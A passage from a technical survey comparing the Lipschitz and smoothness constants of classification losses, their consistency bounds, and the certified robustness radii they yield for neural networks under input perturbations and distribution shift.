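Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p_y^q)/q$, lies between the two. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to zero and equals $1-p_y$ at $q = 1$. Its slope is $p_y^{q-1}$ in size, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{2}\,p_y^q(1-p_y)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_y = q/(1+q)$, and the constant is

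$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{q^q}{(1+q)^{1+q}} .$$

For $q = 0.7$, the loss is steepest at $p_y = 0.41$, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.447. The constant rises to 1.01 at $q = 0.1$ and approaches $\sqrt{2}$ as $q \to 0$.

The lower constants come from smaller gradients on examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. If the true class has probability 0.01 and one rival has nearly all the rest, the gradient has length 1.40 under cross-entropy, 0.056 under generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$, and 0.014 under the mean absolute error. Under the last two losses, a wrongly labelled example therefore has little effect on training, but so does a correctly labelled one that the classifier has not yet learned.

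### Losses without a finite constant

The constants so far are for losses as functions of the scores. If we count softmax as part of the network, the output is a probability vector, and cross-entropy has no finite constant because the slope of $-\log p_y$ is $-1/p_y$, which grows in size without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.69, and so does lowering it from 0.0002 to 0.0001, a change one hundredth the size. Generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ also has no finite constant, since its slope is $p_y^{-0.3}$ in size, but the mean absolute error has constant 1 in $p_y$.

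The usual fix is to clamp the probability, replacing any $p_y$ below a small $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon$, which limits the slope to $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the constant is 1,000, and multiplying it by softmax's constant of 1/2 gives a bound of 500 on the constant in the scores. The direct calculation gives $\sqrt{2}$, about 350 times less. The product is loose because the logarithm is steep where softmax is flat. Clamping also removes the gradient for every example whose true class has a probability below $\varepsilon$, so the classifier cannot learn from the examples it gets most wrong. Computing the constant directly in the scores avoids both problems.

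Like $(1-m)^2$, the square loss $\frac12\|z - e_y\|^2$ has a smoothness constant (here 1) but no Lipschitz constant. Its gradient is $z - e_y$, so it becomes Lipschitz if the scores are bounded. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the constant $2B$ for scores and targets of length at most $B$. A one-hot label has length 1, so the exact constant for classification is $B + 1$. For $B = 10$, this is 11 instead of 20. Applying the square loss to the softmax probabilities $p$ also gives a finite constant. The distance between $p$ and $e_y$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ and softmax has constant 1/2, so the constant in the scores is at most 0.71.

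Normalising the scores can make a loss too steep near zero, rather than far from it. Béthune and colleagues consider a loss based on the cosine of the angle between the score vector and the one-hot label. When all the scores are close to zero, a tiny change can reverse the vector's direction, so the cosine has no finite Lipschitz constant. They therefore divide by the length of the score vector or by a fixed floor, whichever is larger, and obtain a constant of 1 over the floor.

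## Are simpler smooth losses less sensitive than multi-class ones?

The binary logistic loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and multi-class cross-entropy has one of $\sqrt{2}$, but the constants are equal when both losses are functions of the same scores. Smooth losses can have low constants, high constants or no finite constant, so smoothness does not make a loss less sensitive either. A loss becomes more sensitive as the number of classes grows only if it sums over the wrong classes.

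### Binary losses

The table gives the constants of six common binary losses as functions of the margin $m$.

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | none |
| Smoothed hinge | 0 above margin 1, $\frac12(1-m)^2$ from 0 to 1, $\frac12 - m$ below 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 1/4 | 0.096 |
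| Squared hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)^2$ | none | 2 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | none | none |

The smoothed hinge replaces the hinge's kink with a piece of parabola. Its slope is still −1 at every negative margin, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

Like the squared loss, the squared hinge and exponential losses in the last two rows of the table are differentiable but not Lipschitz. At margin −5, the slope is −12 for the squared hinge and −148 for the exponential loss, and both slopes keep getting steeper as the margin decreases.

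### Comparing losses on a common scale

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ between the logistic loss and two-class cross-entropy applies to every binary loss when each class has its own score. The sigmoid loss therefore has constant $\sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.35$ in the scores. With two classes, it equals the mean absolute error $1-p_y$.

The losses also have to be on the same scale. A natural choice is to require every loss to be at least 1 on every wrong prediction, so that the average loss is an upper bound on the error rate. The smallest possible loss should also be 0, because otherwise a loss equal to 1 everywhere would qualify, with a Lipschitz constant of 0. Lemire Paquin and colleagues impose the same two conditions on the losses in their PAC-Bayes bounds.

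A loss can be rescaled by dividing it by its smallest value on any misclassified example, counting ties as errors. If a prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability of at least $p_y$, so $p_y \le 1/2$. Cross-entropy is then at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the mean absolute error at least 0.5, and generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ at least $(1-0.5^{0.7})/0.7 = 0.55$. The Crammer-Singer hinge is at least 1 because the margin is at most 0. The Weston-Watkins hinge is also at least 1 because at least one of its terms is 1 or more.

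Dividing the Euclidean constants from the previous section by these values gives the following.

| Loss | Least loss on an error | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q=0.7$ | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Crammer-Singer hinge | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
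| One-versus-rest logistic | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.28 | 22.8 |
| Summed sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4.74 | 500 |
| Weston-Watkins hinge | 1 | 1.41 | 9.49 | 999 |

The constants in the first four rows do not depend on the number of classes. For cross-entropy, the reason is that the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-s})$ with

$$s = z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j} .$$

This $s$ is a softened margin, which replaces the largest rival score with a smooth approximation. Its gradient has entry 1 for the true class and negative entries adding up to −1 for the rivals, so its length is at most $\sqrt{2}$ for any number of classes. Since $p_y = \sigma(s)$, every loss that depends only on $p_y$ is a binary loss of $s$. The Crammer-Singer hinge is likewise a binary loss of the ordinary margin, so all of these losses are as sensitive with 1,000 classes as with two.

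In a summed loss, every rival class adds a term, and all the terms can be steep at once, so the Lipschitz constant grows with the number of rivals. The smallest possible loss on an error doesn't grow, because a prediction is wrong as soon as one rival's score matches the true class's score. The constant of one-versus-rest logistic loss grows more slowly than those of the pairwise sums, because each of its terms depends on a different score. After rescaling, it is lower than that of cross-entropy for fewer than eight classes, equal at eight, and higher beyond that.

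Averaging the Weston-Watkins hinge over the rivals stops its Lipschitz constant from growing with the number of classes, as shown in the previous section, and gives a constant of 1.05 for ten classes. However, the averaged loss no longer bounds the error rate. Suppose the true class scores 5, one rival scores 5.1 and the other eight score 0. The sum is 1.1 and the average is 0.12. A classifier that made this mistake on every example would have an averaged loss of 0.12 and an error rate of 100%. Restoring the bound requires multiplying the averaged loss by nine, which brings the constant back to 9.49.

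Two other losses with low constants cannot be rescaled at all. The top-$k$ hinge can be zero on a wrong prediction, for instance if one rival beats the true class by 1 and all the others are 10 points behind it. It bounds a different error, that of leaving the true class out of the $k$ highest scores. The unhinged loss can be arbitrarily negative on a wrong prediction. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore limit the score vector to length $r$, then shift and scale the loss to meet both conditions. The resulting constant is

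$$\frac{1}{r}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}}\right)^{-1},$$

which is $2/r$ for three classes, $3/r$ for ten and about $3.41/r$ for very many. It hardly grows with the number of classes, but its size depends on how long the score vectors are.

### The ranking depends on temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ divides the rescaled loss's Lipschitz constant by $T$ but doesn't change the loss at margin 0, so the loss still bounds the zero-one loss. At $T = 2$, the constant for cross-entropy falls from 2.04 to 1.02, but correct predictions need twice the margin to reach the same loss, which makes the average loss a looser bound on the error rate.

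To compare the shapes of binary losses, we can choose each loss's temperature so that the rescaled loss is 1 at margin 0 and 0.5 at margin 1.

| Loss | Rescaled constant in the margin | Margin where the rescaled loss is 0.5 | Constant after matching at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed hinge | 2.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Logistic | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.27 |

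No loss can have a constant below 0.5 here, since every loss has to fall by 0.5 over one unit of margin. The hinge reaches this limit because it falls in a straight line. The sigmoid and smoothed hinge are slightly above it, so the sigmoid no longer has half the hinge's constant. The logistic loss has by far the largest constant, because its slope at very negative margins is twice its slope at margin 0.

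A loss can therefore have a low constant in the previous table because it falls slowly or because it has a favourable shape. At their usual temperatures, the mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy are less sensitive than cross-entropy. With two classes, the mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss, and its advantage over cross-entropy shrinks from a factor of 2.9 to 2.3 after matching.

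### Weak gradients and non-convexity

The small gradients that low-constant losses have on badly misclassified examples are a problem early in training if there are many classes. An untrained classifier gives each class a probability of about $1/K$, where the gradient of the mean absolute error has length

$$\frac1K\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}} .$$

When a network starts training with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, the gradient of the mean absolute error with respect to the logits has length 0.095 for ten classes and 0.010 for 100. Cross-entropy's gradient is $K$ times as long, at 0.95 and 0.99. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026), the mean absolute error reached only 17% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, against 77% for cross-entropy. Multiplying the loss by $K$ fixes the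 initial gradient, but for 100 classes it also raises the Lipschitz constant from 0.35 to 35, and the gradient is then very large for examples whose true class has a probability near one half.

The mean absolute error, the sigmoid loss and generalised cross-entropy are also not convex. A non-constant convex function of the scores must grow without limit in some direction, but these losses never exceed 1, 1 and $1/q$ respectively. With a linear classifier, a convex loss guarantees that every local minimum is a global one, and these losses don't. Convexity of the loss matters less for deep networks, since their training problem isn't convex under any of these losses. A convex loss can also have a low constant. For example, a hinge stretched to reach zero at margin 2 has the same rescaled constant as the sigmoid loss.

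### Consistency: from low surrogate loss to few errors

A surrogate is useful if reducing it also reduces the number of errors. The upper bound on the error rate doesn't ensure this, because when labels are noisy, even the best classifier has a substantial average loss, and the bound is too loose to distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one. Consistency bounds instead compare how far the error rate and the surrogate loss are above their lowest achievable values. If these excesses are $\Delta R$ and $\Delta L$ respectively, the bound has the form $\Delta R \le \Gamma(\Delta L)$, where $\Gamma$ is increasing and $\Gamma(0) = 0$.

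The form of $\Gamma$ follows from what happens at a single input. Suppose that one label has probability $(1+t)/2$ there and the other has $(1-t)/2$. Predicting the less likely label raises the error rate by $t$. For a convex loss $\varphi$ that falls as the margin passes 0, the wrong prediction with the lowest expected loss is at margin 0, so its excess loss is at least

$$\varphi(0) - \min_u \left[\tfrac{1+t}{2}\,\varphi(u) + \tfrac{1-t}{2}\,\varphi(-u)\right].$$

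For the hinge, this is exactly $t$, so $\Delta R \le \Delta L$. For the logistic loss, it is at least $t^2/2$, so $\Delta R \le \sqrt{2\,\Delta L}$. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.02 with the hinge and at most 0.2 with the logistic loss.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, contrast the linear bound of the hinge loss with the square-root bounds of the logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses. They attribute the square root to vanishing curvature near margin 0, but the logistic loss has its greatest curvature there, and this curvature causes the square root. If the probabilities of the two labels differ by a small amount $t$, moving the score from 0 towards the likelier label at first lowers the expected loss at a rate proportional to $t$, but the curvature soon stops the decrease. The total reduction is about $t^2\varphi'(0)^2/(2\varphi''(0))$.

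Faster optimisation offsets the weaker bound for smooth losses. Mohri and Zhong give a rate of $1/T$ for the excess of a smooth convex loss and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the hinge, where $T$ is now the number of training steps. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 steps leave an excess of 0.0001 for the logistic loss and 0.01 for the hinge. The weaker bound takes the square root of the logistic excess, so the guaranteed excess error is about 0.01 for both.

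Mohri and Zhong combine the two advantages by making the loss exactly linear between margins −1 and 1 and attaching smooth tails. In their one-sided version, the linear part extends to all lower margins. With a logistic tail, this loss is $1 + 2\ln 2 - m$ up to margin 1 and $2\log(1+e^{1-m})$ beyond it. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, its smoothness constant is 1/2, and its consistency bound is linear. Its constant is 0.504 in the comparison matched at margin 1, close to the minimum of 0.5. In the two-sided version, a logistic left tail has a slope that approaches −2, so the Lipschitz constant is 2, while an exponential left tail makes the loss non-Lipschitz. For more than two classes, Mohri and Zhong sum over the rivals, so the constant again grows with $K$. With ten classes, the one-sided loss has a rescaled constant of about 4.0, lower than that of the Weston-Watkins hinge but twice that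 of cross-entropy.

### Consistency with many classes

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first consistency bounds of this kind for a family that includes cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. They call its members comp-sum losses. If the classifier can produce any score vector at any input, the bounds take these forms:

| Loss | Bound on the excess error | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
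|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\sqrt{2\,\Delta L}$ | $1.4\sqrt{\Delta L}$ | $1.4\sqrt{\Delta L}$ |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $0<q<1$ | $\sqrt{2K^q\,\Delta L}$ | $3.2\sqrt{\Delta L}$ at $q=0.7$ | $15.9\sqrt{\Delta L}$ at $q=0.7$ |
| Mean absolute error | $K\,\Delta L$ | $10\,\Delta L$ | $1{,}000\,\Delta L$ |

The bound for cross-entropy doesn't depend on the number of classes. At each input, the excess cross-entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between these probabilities by the square root of twice the divergence.

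The factor of $K$ for the mean absolute error comes from inputs where nearly all classes are equally likely. Suppose $K-1$ classes have probability $(1+t)/K$ each and the last class has a probability lower by $t$. If the classifier gives all classes equal scores and breaks the tie in favour of the last class, its excess error is $t$. Its expected loss is $1 - 1/K$ and the best possible is $1 - (1+t)/K$, so the excess loss is only $t/K$. The mean absolute error has a better guarantee than cross-entropy only if the excess loss $\Delta L$ is below $2/K^2$, which is 0.02 for ten classes and 0.000002 for 1,000. Losses whose Lipschitz constants stay low with many classes can therefore have much weaker consistency guarantees.

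These bounds become looser if the classifier is limited. Mao and colleagues add a term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that any one classifier in the chosen set achieves, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable at each input separately. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, the lowest average logistic loss a linear classifier can achieve is 0.69, although its loss at any single point can be as close to 0 as one likes. The gap is therefore 0.69, and including it makes the bound on the error $\sqrt{2 \times 0.69} = 1.18$, which is no restriction because the error cannot exceed 1.

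For some losses, no useful consistency bound exists. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports such cases among multi-class losses, and the Crammer-Singer hinge shows how they arise. Let the highest score belong to class $i$, which has probability $\eta_i$ and leads the runner-up by $d \le 1$. The loss is $1-d$ if class $i$ is the true one and at least $1+d$ otherwise, so the expected loss is at least

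$$\eta_i(1-d) + (1-\eta_i)(1+d) = 1 + (1-2\eta_i)\,d .$$

If no class has a probability above one half, the expected loss is never below 1, even when one class leads by more than 1. Equal scores for all classes give exactly 1, so minimising the expected loss doesn't require giving the most likely class the highest score. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a classifier that gives the third class a lead of 0.001 over the other two has an excess loss of 0.0004 and an excess error of 0.1. Shrinking the lead further reduces the excess loss towards zero without reducing the excess error. If one class has a probability above one half, the expected loss is lowest when that class leads by 1, so this failure doesn't occur.

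Summing the hinges doesn't solve the problem in general. With class probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the Weston-Watkins hinge has its lowest expected loss, 1.6, at scores (1, 1, 0), where the two most likely classes tie. Cross-entropy has a larger rescaled constant than the Crammer-Singer hinge, but its minimiser always ranks the classes by their probabilities.

Consistency is harder to achieve when the aim is robustness to perturbed inputs. The target is then the adversarial zero-one loss, which is 1 if any perturbation of a permitted size makes the prediction wrong. A common approach is to minimise the largest value of a convex surrogate over the permitted perturbations, but Zhong shows that, under mild assumptions on the classifiers, this has no useful consistency bound. Mao and colleagues propose smooth adversarial comp-sum losses, which add a related smooth term to the ordinary loss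 and do have consistency bounds. There is reason to expect the added term to help, because the loss at a perturbed input is at most the ordinary loss plus the loss's Lipschitz constant times the change in the scores. Zhong reports that these losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, an established robust training method, on both clean and attacked inputs in every setting tested. Accuracy on attacked inputs was measured with two attack methods, so it is not certified.

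### Symmetrised losses

Some losses with low Lipschitz constants come from work on wrong labels. Suppose a share $p$ of the training labels is replaced by labels drawn uniformly at random. The expected loss becomes $1-p$ times the loss on clean labels plus $p$ times the loss averaged over all possible labels. A loss is called symmetric if that average is the same for every score vector. With a symmetric loss, the noise doesn't change which classifier minimises the expected loss.

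Lemire Paquin and colleagues make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over the labels:

$$L^{\text{sym}}(z,y) = L(z,y) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K L(z,k).$$

Cross-entropy becomes the unhinged loss, because the logarithmic term is the same for every label and cancels. The squared distance between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot label becomes a multiple of the mean absolute error, plus a constant. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also prove that the unhinged loss is, up to scale and an added constant, the only non-constant symmetric loss that is convex, treats all classes alike and never increases as the true class's score rises. A symmetric loss adds up to a constant over all labels, so the loss for each label equals that constant minus the losses for the other labels. Since those are convex, each loss is concave as well as convex, and must therefore be a linear function plus a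 constant.

With two classes, symmetrising a loss cannot raise its Lipschitz constant. The symmetrised loss is $(\varphi(m) - \varphi(-m))/2$, whose slope at $m$ is the average of the original slopes at $m$ and $-m$. By the same argument, symmetrising cannot raise the smoothness constant. The logistic loss becomes $-m/2$, so its Lipschitz constant falls from 1 to 1/2 and its smoothness constant from 1/4 to 0. The hinge loss keeps its Lipschitz constant of 1 because its slope is −1 on both sides of margin 0.

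Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that this still holds when the symmetrised loss is rescaled to bound the zero-one loss on a limited range of margins. The original loss must be convex and non-increasing, at least 1 at margin 0, and 0 at the top of the range. For example, the logistic loss can be shifted and scaled to be 1 at margin 0 and 0 at margin 5. On margins from −5 to 5, its Lipschitz constant is then 1.45, while the symmetrised and rescaled version is $1 - m/5$, with a constant of 0.2. Much of this reduction comes from the new loss falling more slowly, as it would with a higher temperature; a correct prediction with margin 1 has a loss of 0.8 instead of 0.45. A hinge stretched to reach zero at margin 5 is the same function on this range.

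The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more classes. At the scores (0.5, 0, −1), the gradient of the Crammer-Singer hinge is (−1, 1, 0) if the first class is the true one, (1, −1, 0) if the second is, and (1, 0, −1) if the third is. The average of these gradients is (1/3, 0, −1/3). Subtracting it from the first gradient gives (−4/3, 1, 1/3), which has length 1.70, above the original constant of 1.41. For ten classes, the same calculation gives 2.08. For cross-entropy, however, symmetrising lowers the constant with any number of classes, from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$.

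In practice, the unhinged loss needs bounded scores, because it falls without limit as the true class's score rises. In their main experiments, Lemire Paquin and colleagues divide the score vector by its length, or by 0.00001 if the length is smaller, much as in the cosine-based loss of the previous section. As a function of the original scores, the unhinged loss for ten classes then has a Lipschitz constant of about 95,000, reached only when all the scores are almost zero. The slope is far lower at ordinary scores, at most 0.095 for score vectors of length 10, so a global constant would be useless for this version of the loss.

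The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether lower curvature helps. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also combine the unhinged loss, with weight $1-\alpha$, and $K$ times the mean absolute error, with weight $\alpha$, so the smoothness constant is proportional to $\alpha$. On CIFAR-100, tuning on validation data selected $\alpha = 2$ when the learning rate fell gradually and $\alpha = 0.25$ when it dropped once near the end, an eightfold difference in curvature.

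## What does the constant guarantee when an input is perturbed?

The Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network together limit how much a perturbation can raise the loss. The margin and the network constant alone are enough to certify a radius within which the prediction stays the same. This radius is never smaller than the one derived from the bound on the loss.

### How far a perturbation can raise the loss

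By the composition rule from the first section, a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most the loss constant $\lambda$ times the network constant $\Lambda$ times $\varepsilon$:

$$\ell(g(x+\delta), y) \;\le\; \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda\Lambda\varepsilon .$$

*Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) derives the same product by differentiating. The bound depends on the perturbation only through its length, so it covers deliberate attacks, random noise and sensor faults. For cross-entropy and a 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of length 0.5 raises the loss by at most 0.71.

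That is far too pessimistic for an example that the network classifies correctly, and the current value of the loss gives a sharper bound. Cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the softened margin from the previous section, which has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{2}$ in the scores. The perturbation can therefore lower $s$ by at most $\sqrt{2}\Lambda\varepsilon$. Writing $\ell$ and $\ell'$ for the loss before and after, this gives

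$$\ell' \le \log\!\left(1 + (e^{\ell}-1)\,e^{\sqrt{2}\Lambda\varepsilon}\right).$$

With two classes and a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13. The perturbation of length 0.5 can raise it to 0.24, whereas the first bound allows a loss of up to 0.83. The two bounds nearly agree at a margin of −5, where the loss can rise by 0.70 and the first bound allows a rise of 0.71.

### Average loss when the data distribution shifts

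People often use a network on data that differ systematically from its training data, such as photographs from another camera. Call the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$. The Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ (of order 1) is the smallest average distance by which the inputs must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If every input keeps its label as it moves, we can apply the bound above to each input and its new position. Averaging over all inputs gives

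$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\Lambda\, W(P,Q).$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) bounds the worst-case average loss over all distributions within distance $\rho$ of $P$. This loss is at most the average loss under $P$ plus $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input.

*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith et al., 2018) proves that if an attacker moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the average loss can't exceed the worst-case average loss over distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The loss under attack can be much lower than this bound, because a shift of the distribution may leave most inputs unchanged and move a few very far.

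For logistic regression with a weight vector of length 1, a margin of 2 on every example, and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 0.1.

| Share of inputs moved | Distance moved | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.079 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.098 |

Each row uses the whole budget, and the rise approaches 0.1 as the shift concentrates on fewer inputs. The bound is therefore tight here, although the distributions that come close to it do not resemble those a change of camera would produce.

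*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), in a lemma on worst-case risk, gives a general condition for the bound to be exact: the loss's average slope between a fixed point and very distant points must approach its Lipschitz constant. A loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the input always meets this condition, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also reports that the bound is exact for such losses at order 1. Cross-entropy and the hinge losses meet the condition if the classifier is linear and its inputs can be any vectors. But pixel values have a limited range, so an image classifier's inputs can't move arbitrarily far, and the bound is usually loose.

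Deep networks aren't convex in their inputs, so Cranko and colleagues treat only the last layer exactly and multiply its constant by the constant of the layers below, which gives an upper bound. For cross-entropy on a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, they state that the constant is at most the spectral norm $\|W\|$, but this omits a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For example, with two classes and $W$ equal to the identity, $\|W\| = 1$ but the slope of the loss approaches $\sqrt{2}$.

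A shift may also change labels. Cranko and colleagues allow for this by counting a change of label as a move of length $\kappa$. Under cross-entropy, changing the label from $y$ to $y'$ raises the loss by $z_y - z_{y'}$. If the scores differ by 10 and the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in the input, $\kappa$ must be at least 10. Otherwise, changing the label raises the loss by more per unit of length than moving the input can.

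The average loss may rise only slightly even when the loss on a few examples rises sharply. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* extends the bound to the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction $\beta$ of examples with the highest loss. The bound on the increase is then $1/\beta$ times as large, or 10 times for the worst tenth, because the whole shift may fall on those examples.

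To bound the error rate after a shift, we can use any loss that is at least 1 on every error, not only the training loss. Suppose the average cross-entropy is 0.2, the network constant is 1 and the shift is 0.1. The new average is at most $0.2 + 0.1\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.34. Cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$ on every error, so dividing by $\ln 2$ bounds the error rate at about 49%. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$ and is flat elsewhere, often gives a tighter bound. Its constant is $\sqrt{2}/\gamma$, and its average is at most the share of examples with margin below $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, if 5% of examples have a margin below 2 before the shift, the error rate afterwards is at most about $0.05 + 0.07 = 12\%$.

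### The margin certificate

For a single input, the more useful guarantee is a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $m$ its lead over the runner-up, which is the margin if the prediction is correct. For each rival $j$, the lead $z_c - z_j$ is the product of the score vector with a vector that has entries 1 and −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality a perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\Lambda\|\delta\|$. Every lead starts at $m$ or more and so stays positive as long as

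$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With scores (4, 1, −2) and a network constant of 1, it is $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network, given an upper bound on $\Lambda$.

The loss constant doesn't appear in this formula. If two training runs with different losses ended in the same network, all the certified radii would be the same. The loss affects the radii only through the margins and the network constant that training produces. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't change the radii, because it multiplies both $m$ and $\Lambda$ by 10.

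Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction for every nearby image. In the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts the same class is stable at every distance, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if its prediction is both stable and correct.

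The certificate is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. With two classes, it equals that distance if the score difference falls at its maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed so that the score difference has slope 1 everywhere near the boundary and therefore equals the distance to it.

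### Other norms and tighter constants

The proof works for any $\ell_p$ norm if Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy-Schwarz. Luo and colleagues give the result as

$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{m}{2^{\,1-1/p}\,\Lambda_p},$$

where $\Lambda_p$ is the network constant with both inputs and scores measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. The factor in front of $\Lambda_p$ is 1 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for the Euclidean norm and 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

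A Euclidean certificate also covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but for large inputs it requires a large margin. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 8/255, a common test size, can produce a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 2.46 to certify its prediction against a perturbation of that length.

The certificate gets tighter if the constant directly bounds the change in score differences. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6).

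| What the constant limits | Certified radius | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| each score separately, by $L$ | $m/(2L)$ | $0.50\,m$ |
| the score vector, by $\Lambda$ | $m/(\sqrt{2}\Lambda)$ | $0.53\,m$ |
| the score difference, by $C$ | $m/C$ | $1.58\,m$ |

The first version appears in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018). The last is the exact distance to the boundary. It is three times as large as the others because the two weight vectors point in similar directions, so most perturbations raise or lower both scores together without changing the prediction.

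The same improvement applies to the last layer of a deep network. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) that if the final classifier is stable within distance $r$ of its input and the layers below have Lipschitz constant $L$, the whole network is stable within $r/L$. One can therefore compute $r$ exactly from the differences between the last layer's weight vectors and use a Lipschitz bound only for the layers below.

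Replacing the global constant by a local one can enlarge the radius further. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the local version. For a ball of radius $R$ around the input, let $C_j(R)$ be the largest slope of $z_c - z_j$ inside the ball, measured in the dual norm. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the lead over class $j$ changes by the integral of its slope, which is at most $C_j(R)\|\delta\|$ as long as the line stays inside the ball. The certified radius is therefore

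$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{z_c(x)-z_j(x)}{C_j(R)}\right\}.$$

The cap at $R$ is necessary because the slope may be larger outside the ball. Suppose the lead is 3, and its slope is at most 1 within distance 2 of the input and at most 10 beyond. The global constant certifies a radius of 0.3. The local bound with $R = 2$ certifies a radius of 2, and the prediction could change at a distance as small as 2.1.

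Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this situation is typical of a good classifier, whose scores hardly change within a class but change sharply between classes. The sharp transitions determine the global constant even though most inputs are far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They evaluated these bounds for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and note that the computation required grows quickly with more layers. Luo and colleagues report that integer programming gives exact local constants, but only for small networks.

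### What the value of the loss certifies

The loss also leads to a certificate. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive it as follows. Let $\ell_0$ be a threshold such that every prediction with a loss below $\ell_0$ is correct. An attack must raise the loss to at least $\ell_0$, and the loss rises by at most $\lambda\Lambda$ per unit of distance, so the prediction is safe within a radius of

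$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(g(x), y)}{\lambda\Lambda}.$$

For cross-entropy the threshold is again $\ln 2$. The label $y$ can be the predicted class if the true one is unknown.

For any loss, this radius is at most the margin radius. Lowering the top score by $m/2$ and raising the runner-up by $m/2$ produces a tie, where the loss is at least $\ell_0$. This step has length $m/\sqrt{2}$, so $\ell_0 - \ell \le \lambda m/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\lambda\Lambda$ gives $(\ell_0 - \ell)/(\lambda\Lambda) \le m/(\sqrt{2}\Lambda)$, and the right side is the margin radius.

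For cross-entropy the gap is large. The table shows the certified radii for two classes and a network constant of 1.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | From the loss | From the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
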